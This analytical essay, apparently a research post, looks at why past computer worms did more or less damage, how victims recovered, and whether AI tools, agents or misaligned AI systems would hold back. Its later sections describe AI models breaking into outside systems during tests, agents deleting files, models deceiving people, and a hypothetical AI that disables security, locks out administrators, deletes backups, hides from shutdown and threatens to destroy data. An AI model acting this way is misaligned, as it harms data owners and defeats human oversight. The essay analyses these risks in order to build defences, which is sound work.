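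Their other reason for doubting totals above $100 billion is that damage may grow more slowly than infections, since a company that has already shut down has little more to lose. In CyRiM's model, by contrast, losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of infected machines, or slightly faster. A company with about half its machines infected loses nearly seven days' revenue, and one with about 5% infected loses half a day's. Neither study offers measurements to support its assumption. Maersk's experience favours the idea of an early shutdown, because its staff disconnected the whole network, but the company did not have to rebuild the machines the worm had not reached.

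The $100 billion figure also relies partly on the Bashe scenarios, which Halstead and Righetti use to check their own extrapolations. The scenarios imply a loss of about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected machine, far below the $17,000 Halstead and Righetti estimated for NotPetya. They take this as some evidence that their own figure is too high for a worm that infects the whole world. But the Bashe model leaves out lost data, so its estimate may be too low for a wiper.

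### Why a similar worm might do less damage now

Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would be near the upper end of what is feasible today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. EternalBlue gave attackers control of a machine through a single flaw, but they now usually need to combine three or four to gain the same control. Security programs also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a machine suddenly scanning the network, so they may catch a worm nobody has seen before.

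People also install patches faster now. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install one. When Microsoft patched serious flaws in its Exchange mail software in 2021, owners had fixed 80% of the servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23. This was probably faster than usual, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the cost of a major data-damaging worm today. They stress that modern defences are hard to judge because much of what the most capable attackers can do is secret. They also expect AI that finds and exploits flaws to raise the risk for between two weeks and three months, because it could speed up attacks more than it speeds up the installation of patches.

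Nearly all of these improvements limit a worm's reach but do not help an owner whose disk it has already wiped. If defences against infection have improved more than backups have, the payload will matter more for the machines that a future worm does infect.

### Which machines a worm infects

Multiplying infections by an average cost also hides large differences between victims. In CyRiM's model, a company in the largest class, with more than 2,000 employees, has over 1,500 times the daily revenue of a small one but only 50 times as many devices, so each device supports about 30 times as much revenue. The model has more infected companies in Europe than in the United States, yet Europe's loss is about a third smaller, mainly because more of its companies are small. These results follow from the model's assumptions, but the assumption that a large company has more revenue to lose is reasonable.

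In the real cases too, the damage depended partly on whose machines the worm infected. NotPetya carried the same payload into Maersk and the advertising company WPP, but Maersk lost at least 16 times as much. Some of that gap is due to WPP's less connected network, and some to the kind of business, since a closed port stops other people's trade while an advertising agency can often deliver its work a few days late. Slammer infected fewer than a hundredth as many machines as Conficker, yet it disrupted an emergency service and caused flight cancellations because of where those machines were.

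NotPetya's measurable indirect losses fell on customers with few other suppliers. An identical wiper would therefore probably have caused smaller losses if it had hit companies that were easier to replace, even with the same number of infections.

The claim is therefore too strong when applied to total cost. Reach explains more of the difference in cost between past worms than the payload does, and the choice of victims may matter as much as the payload. Comparing NotPetya with WannaCry does not support the claim, because the cost estimates are too uncertain and the victims too different.

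The payload can still multiply a worm's damage many times over, and it is the easiest part of a working worm for an attacker to change. Conficker's makers could have sent a wiper to nearly a million machines without finding a new flaw. The modest damage from a worm like that is therefore weak evidence that the next one with the same reach would also do little.

### What determines recovery

The pattern for recovery is much clearer. The Morris worm, Slammer, Welchia and Conficker left their victims' files intact, although they reached anywhere from a few thousand machines to ten million. ILOVEYOU, Witty, WannaCry and NotPetya, which reached between about 12,000 machines and 50 million, all left some victims with damaged files. A worm's payload is therefore a good guide to whether a particular victim had to restore data, while the number of machines it infected is almost no help.

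Part of the link between payload and damage is true by definition, since a worm that does not touch files cannot damage them. Recovery time is better evidence of the payload's effect. Owners could clear the Morris worm or Slammer by restarting and patching a machine. According to CyRiM, 595 doctors' practices in England infected by WannaCry needed a technician to visit and rebuild their machines before anyone could patch them. TNT Express, the European subsidiary through which NotPetya hit FedEx, could not recover all of its systems, and its revenue and profits had not returned to normal by its year-end report.

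These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of payload from that of reach. NotPetya infected almost every Windows machine in some companies, so their recovery would have been slow even with a milder payload.

Shai-Hulud is a better comparison, because its November and May versions spread in much the same way once they had valid credentials. The change in payload was enough to put victims' files at risk if they followed the standard advice to revoke stolen tokens immediately, though nobody knows how many people lost files.

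Backups are the main rival explanation for how much damage a worm does. At Maersk, the same payload hit servers that staff could restore from recent backups and domain controllers that had no backups, whose data survived only by luck. Whether Maersk could restore what the payload had damaged therefore depended on whether an intact copy existed.

A payload can also attack backups. WannaCry encrypted some of them, and the harshest Bashe worm deletes them all. A backup helps only if the worm cannot reach it, which depends on how the owner stored it as well as on the attacker's code. A company can recover from a wiper if it keeps a recent copy offline, but it may not recover from even a fairly crude wiper if its only copy is on the same network as the original data.

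A worm's payload determines whether victims can recover their data when they have no safe copy. When they do have one, a destructive payload mainly makes recovery slower and more expensive. Theft is an exception, because a backup does not help anyone take back a leaked document.

Reach matters more for recovery when a worm infects everything at once, because machines that hold copies of one another's data, as Maersk's controllers did, then fail together. Companies also rely on outside help to recover, as Maersk did when it drew on hundreds of consultants and a large supply of new computers. CyRiM expects replacing machines to take longer in a global attack because so many companies would be buying them at the same time. ILOVEYOU is the only worm in the table that damaged data on tens of millions of machines, and it did so in 2000, when far fewer businesses needed computers to keep working.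 No past case shows how long recovery would take if hundreds of thousands of companies had to rebuild their networks in the same month.

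## Why most worms did not destroy data, and whether AI systems would hold back

Only four of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti studied damaged data. If the makers of the other 13 chose not to damage data, people with different motives may choose otherwise. If they tried and failed, better programmers could succeed. Restraint here means choosing to do less harm than one could, whatever the motive. A thief who leaves machines running because he needs them shows restraint, but a hacker whose data-erasing code fails because of a bug does not.

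### What the worms' makers wanted

Lone hackers seem to have cared more about spreading their viruses than about destruction. Garfinkel wrote in 2003 that a small group of teenagers and young adults had produced many of the viruses of the previous 20 years, competing with their friends and with antivirus companies. These young virus writers soon learned that anyone could write a program that erased a disk. By the mid-1990s, a virus writer who wanted to impress other hackers had to find clever ways to make a virus spread and to stay ahead of the antivirus companies.

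Sasser, a 2004 worm, fits this account. The authorities suspected that its author wanted to prove his skill, and the worm carried no destructive payload even though it had full control of at least half a million machines. But the author of ILOVEYOU apparently wanted to prove his skill too, and his worm corrupted documents beyond repair, so a wish to show off does not guarantee a mild payload.

Garfinkel also suspected that a secret information-warfare laboratory had released some of the worms to test a future weapon. He thought they carried "dummy payloads" because a test only has to prove that the weapon works. He noted that none of them had used a previously unknown flaw, which would be too valuable to reveal in a test. Fred Cohen, the virus researcher, doubted that government laboratories were responsible but conceded that smaller groups or individuals might have released weakened versions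 of their worms.

Little evidence supports the theory. Halstead and Righetti attribute none of the 15 major worms before 2017 to a state, though they could not identify even the type of attacker for four of them. The lack of new flaws also has a simpler explanation, since an amateur can exploit a published flaw far more easily than find a new one. Garfinkel's warning holds even without the theory, since someone could have spread a destructive payload in the same ways.

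Criminals who earn money from infected machines need to keep them running, because a wiped computer can't send spam or flood a website with traffic. The gang behind Storm Worm (2007) flooded the websites of anti-spam groups and security companies for paying customers. Conficker's makers used the machines they could still reach to send spam and commit fraud.

Ransomware earns money by damaging data, but a worm is a poor way to deliver it. Halstead and Righetti point out that negotiating with many victims costs more than negotiating with a few rich ones. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in its code and payment system. North Korea has made much more from targeted thefts, which brought in $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

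Gangs also fear prosecution. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested the DarkSide group after its attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. BlackMatter, another ransomware gang, avoids certain sectors for this reason. Neither gang used a worm, but a worm is harder to keep away from such targets. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal gang that released a worm expecting it to cause broad destruction. TeamPCP's worm of March 2026, which was meant to wipe Iranian machines, comes closest to an exception.

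The threat of prison did less to deter individuals. Hackers kept releasing worms for years after the author of Melissa pleaded guilty.

States have other reasons to hold back. A worm may damage the state that launched it or its allies, and other governments may retaliate. A state that has found a serious software flaw can instead use it for espionage, which other governments largely tolerate. NotPetya did considerable damage in Russia, and Halstead and Righetti report that Russia has not released a worm since. They suggest that it may have become more cautious, but add that it may lack the technical capacity or prefer to save its best tools for spying.

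Blowback is a weaker deterrent for a state with few computers to lose. Garfinkel's friends in the military used to say that the United States would never mount a cyberattack campaign because it had the most computers and so the most to lose. North Korea has little infrastructure exposed to the internet, but its worm could still have hit China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade.

### Mistakes and defences

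Some worms were mild by accident. SirCam (2001) carried code to delete every file on a machine under certain conditions, but according to Halstead and Righetti a bug stopped the code from working. Nobody knows how common such failures were.

In 2003, Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in response to the worms. The next year it changed a default setting in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date machines from 5% to 90%. By 2004, its new email filters caught more than 90% of spam. A 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, cited by Halstead and Righetti, found that the average effort needed to write malicious software rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU had taken about two person-weeks.

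These changes help explain why major worms became rare after 2005. They don't explain why most earlier worms left data intact, because patches and filters don't change the payload of a worm that gets through. Backups don't change the payload either, although they reduce what the victim loses. None of these defenses depends on the attacker's restraint, so they would protect victims just as well from an attacker who showed none.

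### GovAI's table of motives

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI list the probable aim of each of the 17 worms. The table below groups the worms by aim and adds the number in each group that damaged data. Four worms appear twice because they may have had two aims.

| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases | Worms that damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4 | 2 | WannaCry |
| Broad destruction | 0 | 4 | ILOVEYOU |
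| Damage to a chosen target | 2 | 2 | NotPetya |
| Proof of skill | 0 | 2 | ILOVEYOU |
| Unknown | | 5 | SirCam |

Every group contains exactly one data-damaging worm, so an attacker's aim does not predict the payload well. Three of the four worms whose makers may have wanted broad destruction did not damage data. Melissa and Sasser jammed networks, and Code Red defaced and flooded websites. But with only four data-damaging worms in the set, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

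Halstead and Righetti argue that the five worms with unknown aims were probably not meant to make money, because they had no obvious way of doing so. They conclude that the makers wanted either destruction or recognition. This conclusion is premature, because Swen and Nimda could each have been the first step in a scheme to make money. Swen disabled antivirus programs and firewalls, which left machines open to other malicious software, and Nimda gave attackers a high level of access.

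The classification is also debatable. It counts SirCam as data-damaging even though its eraser failed, but doesn't count Klez, whose time-delayed eraser Weaver and colleagues described in 2003.

### The survey on willingness

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey question was how likely it was that, within a year, at least one attacker of a given type would be willing to release a data-damaging worm if able to. The table shows the median answers beside Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

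| Type of attacker | Estimated number | Experts | Forecasters | Halstead and Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyists | about 1 million | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Lone professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 99% | 85% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 4% |
| State teams of about 100, as in North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 | 57% | 18% | 4% |
| State teams of about 1,000, as in the United States, China or Russia | about 5 | 35% | 5% | 3% |

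Only four experts and 13 forecasters answered these questions. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study. With four experts, one person changing their mind could shift a median by many points. The widest disagreement is over gangs, at 4% against 90%. Halstead and Righetti rely on the lack of precedents and on the risks to a gang of harming a whole country. They concede that a terrorist group of the same size might not care about those risks.

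The percentages describe whole groups, so they depend heavily on how many attackers each group contains. If N attackers decide independently and each has the same chance p of being willing, then:

chance that at least one is willing = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Halstead and Righetti's table implies values for p, though they don't calculate them. The experts' estimate of 90% for a million hobbyists implies that about one hobbyist in 430,000 would be willing in a given year. Their estimate of 35% for five top states implies about one state in 12. The forecasters' figures imply one hobbyist in 220,000 and one state in 100. Both sets of estimates imply that a single top state is thousands of times more likely to be willing than a single hobbyist. Nearly all hobbyists would hold back, but they are a danger as a group because there are so many of them.

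The same formula shows why the spread of ability matters more than a change in motives. If AI enabled a quarter of professional hackers, regardless of their motives, to build such a worm, the chance that at least one of them was also willing would be 38% a year on the experts' figures and 68% on the forecasters'. If only one in a hundred had the ability and motives were the same, the chance would be 2% to 5% a year.

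Since 2005, few people or governments have been both able and willing to release a major data-damaging worm. North Korea and Russia were exceptions in 2017, after others had leaked the NSA's tools. The pattern fits the earlier years less well. Lone hackers could then spread worms to millions of machines, but in Halstead and Righetti's data they released data-damaging ones in only two of the eight years from 1998 to 2005.

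The medians of 85% to 99% for lone hackers may therefore be too high. Halstead and Righetti support their own estimates with a count of four to nine destructively motivated worms from that period, but most did not damage data. However, their data leave out smaller worms such as Witty, so the true rate could be higher than two years in eight. Even a much lower willingness would be dangerous if many more people could act on it.

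### Which explanations carry over to AI

Halstead and Righetti consider only people who use AI. The comparison below applies the same explanations to AI systems that act on their own, which is a new argument that published work only partly supports.

| Explanation | People using AI as a tool | AI agent that does harm as a side effect | AI system with harmful aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or display | Still applies | Absent | Probably absent |
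| Fear of prosecution | Still applies | Affects the operator only | Absent, though the system might avoid being shut down |
| Need for working machines | Still applies | Covers only machines the task needs | Applies while the system depends on those machines |
| Blowback and reprisal | Still applies to states | Affects the operator only | Applies if the harm would reach the system's own hosts |
| Error or lack of skill | Weaker | A cause of harm | Weaker as systems improve |
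| Patches and backups | Still apply | Still apply | Apply unless the system disables them |

### AI as a tool of human attackers

When a person uses AI to build a worm, the person still chooses the payload. A gang that sends spam from infected machines will still need those machines to work, and a state will still fear reprisal. AI mainly removes the protection that came from worm writers' mistakes and lack of skill. A competent coding assistant might have found the bug in SirCam's file-deleting code or the faults in WannaCry's payment system.

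AI could also weaken some of the other reasons that most worms did not destroy data. A chatbot could negotiate with thousands of ransomware victims more cheaply than people could. States would worry less about blowback if AI helped them keep a worm off their own computers. And if anyone could produce a fast-spreading worm, writing one would no longer impress other hackers. Those who wanted to stand out might turn to destruction or lose interest in worms. These are untested conjectures.

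In the survey, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI lets a quarter of professional hackers develop the kind of powerful exploit that WannaCry and NotPetya used. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

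### An AI agent that does harm as a side effect

Halstead and Righetti divide the effects of an attack into those the attacker intended, side effects the attacker foresaw, and side effects nobody foresaw. WannaCry's makers wanted money and must have foreseen the disruption, while NotPetya's damage to Russian companies was probably unforeseen. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI agents because an agent can harm people without intending to.

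An agent working on an ordinary task has no more reason to wipe disks at random than Morris had. This gives some protection, since destroying a stranger's files rarely helps with anything. But an agent may have a reason to delete files when doing so helps with its task. For instance, an agent short of storage might delete files it takes to be useless. A person in the same position might also think about prison or the owner of the files, but an agent will do so only if its training or instructions make it.

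The operator of an AI system, by contrast, can be sued or lose customers, so fear of the consequences still restrains the system indirectly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such pressures lead operators to catch dangerous systems early. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes commands too literally would therefore fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

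This is a good argument about deployment, but it assumes that early failures happen somewhere harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, before anyone had given them an important job. The failures warned the companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but part of the harm fell on outsiders.

Patches and backups protect against an AI agent as they do against any other intruder. Backups may even work better, because an agent that gets into a company's files by accident has no particular reason to look for them.

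### An AI system with harmful aims of its own

A court can't imprison an AI system, and a system that expects no future dealings with people has little use for a good reputation. Fear of prosecution and the need for working machines, the two explanations that best fit criminal gangs, would therefore have to take a different form for AI systems, and the published argument about resources provides one.

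In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. He said that unless designers counteract these tendencies, any sufficiently advanced system will have "drives" such as protecting itself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom made a similar case. First, a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Second, sufficiently intelligent systems with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal.

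Neither work is about worms, but their reasoning applies to them fairly directly. Computers are useful for almost any goal a program might have. A running machine can do calculations, earn money or host another copy of the system. Wiping its disk would end these uses and destroy information that might be useful later. So a system that had taken over a million computers would usually have a reason to keep them working, much as Conficker's makers did.

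An AI system would also have a reason to avoid attention. Conficker became so conspicuous that its makers could not use it without risking prison. A system that aimed to keep running would face a similar problem, because attention could get it switched off. By this argument, an AI system with harmful aims might do less visible damage than an angry teenager.

The same reasoning is also grounds for expecting harm, because defenders are an obstacle to almost any goal. A system that protects itself has reasons to disable security programs, lock out administrators and delete the backups that would let the owner start again without it. Conficker did some of this without touching its victims' documents. An attack can therefore leave a hospital's computers running but prevent the staff from using them.

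An AI system could also threaten to destroy data to deter people from removing it. The version of Shai-Hulud released in May 2026 used this method, deleting files when somebody revoked a stolen token. Such a system would have a reason to spare data while nobody interfered, but also to carry out the threat at least once so that people believed it.

An AI system that needs other people's computers has a reason not to destroy them, but only for as long as it needs them. A system with enough computers of its own could destroy the rest and lose little by it, and a system whose final goal was destruction would preserve machines only until they had served their purpose. The need for computers is therefore a reason to expect some delay before the damage, but it doesn't limit how much damage the system eventually does.

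Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until better measurements resolved the doubt. They expect people to keep control of important decisions, and they think a system trained to pursue one simple objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous.

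The most direct reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to overturn assumptions about what AI can't do. The disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become and how much control people will keep. The history of worms has little bearing on either question, because no worm has had aims of its own.

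### Trained-in values

Omohundro's drives appear only if designers fail to counteract them, and AI companies try to prevent them by training their models to refuse harmful requests and to care about the people their actions affect. If the training works, it could be a better restraint than most worm writers had, because it wouldn't depend on the chance of being caught.

The evidence suggests that safeguards do not reliably stop human attackers from using AI. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that developers do not have to build safeguards into their models, and that attackers can cheaply remove them, especially from open-weight models. Users have also bypassed closed models' safeguards with prompts, and thieves could steal a model's weights. Several of Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. That would still help,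 since these attackers are the largest group.

The incidents of July 2026 are the most relevant evidence in the record of worms and intrusions for agents acting on their own. Both companies had trained their models to behave safely, but under those conditions the training did not stop the models from breaking into real systems. It might still have stopped them from wiping a company's disks. The incidents did not test this, because nobody had given the models a reason to do so.

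It is harder to know whether trained-in values would hold in a system that was hiding its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They note that developers can look inside a model, which gives them an advantage over anyone judging a human suspect. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes alignment as unsolved and concludes that safety can't rest on training alone. This conclusion carries more weight because the people who jointly wrote the article disagree about much else.

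Trained-in values also differ from human restraint in how widely a single flaw can spread. A million hobbyists decide separately, so at least one of them will probably decide badly. The decisions of a million copies of one model are not independent, because the copies share the same training. If that training is sound, nearly all of them may hold back, but a flaw in it could lead them all to do damage at once in the same situation. This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that a weakness in one widely used model would expose every application built on it, which they compare to the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

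### The case for resilience

If motives are hard to predict and trained-in values are unreliable, it makes sense to prepare for attackers who don't hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing this through resilience, which they define, following earlier writers, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Defences such as better security for important infrastructure should work against a criminal, a state or a misaligned AI system, so defenders don't need to know in advance which will attack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that resilience, now the most neglected defence, "must become central", and they treat alignment as only one of several defences.

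In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society responded to worms by making software more secure, not by restricting access to computers or the internet. It paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and installed patches sooner.

The record supports the paper's explanation of why worms became rarer, but every measure in its example prevents infections. None of them restores a wiped disk, and the list omits backups. The example is therefore good evidence that defenders can limit a worm's reach, but it provides little evidence about whether victims can recover from a destructive payload.

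NotPetya is a better test of recovery, because Maersk recovered through backups and outside help, not the attackers' goodwill. But the only copy of its network directory to survive did so because of a power cut, so even one of the world's largest shipping companies was only partly prepared.

The Morris worm and Slammer didn't damage any files, so the quick recoveries from them are weaker evidence of resilience. Those recoveries depended partly on the attackers' choice of payload, and defenders can't count on future attackers to make the same choice.

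Mild payloads also limited the damage done while defenders learned. Microsoft improved its security only after several years of worms, most of which did not destroy data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. If the same worms had carried working code to erase data, they would have done far more damage before security improved. The argument that society adapted before and can adapt again is strongest if the next attackers also start with mild payloads.

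People also spend too little on resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and blame slow and divided government. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) attributes the shortfall to incentives, since whoever invests in resilience bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefits. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) adds that resilience is hard to reward because it is hard to measure. Maersk's plan to divide its network stalled because there was no such reward.

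Restricting AI itself is an alternative to building resilience. If the main danger is that more people will be able to do damage, as the survey implies, limiting who gets the most capable models seems natural. Halstead and Righetti's median respondents thought that two such policies would reduce the risk: keeping models closed behind safeguards, and giving defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and they fear that governments would need ever harsher controls to extend the delay. They accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it. The two positions are closer than they look, since a delay does little good unless people use it to patch systems and make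 backups.

Halstead and Righetti note that malicious software with an ordinary user's access may be unable to damage backups, and that attackers usually seek administrator access first. A more capable attacker, human or AI, would get it more often. No program can reach an offline copy, so that defence depends least on the attacker's skill or motives. The owner still has to connect the copy to restore the data, and must first be sure that the network is clean.
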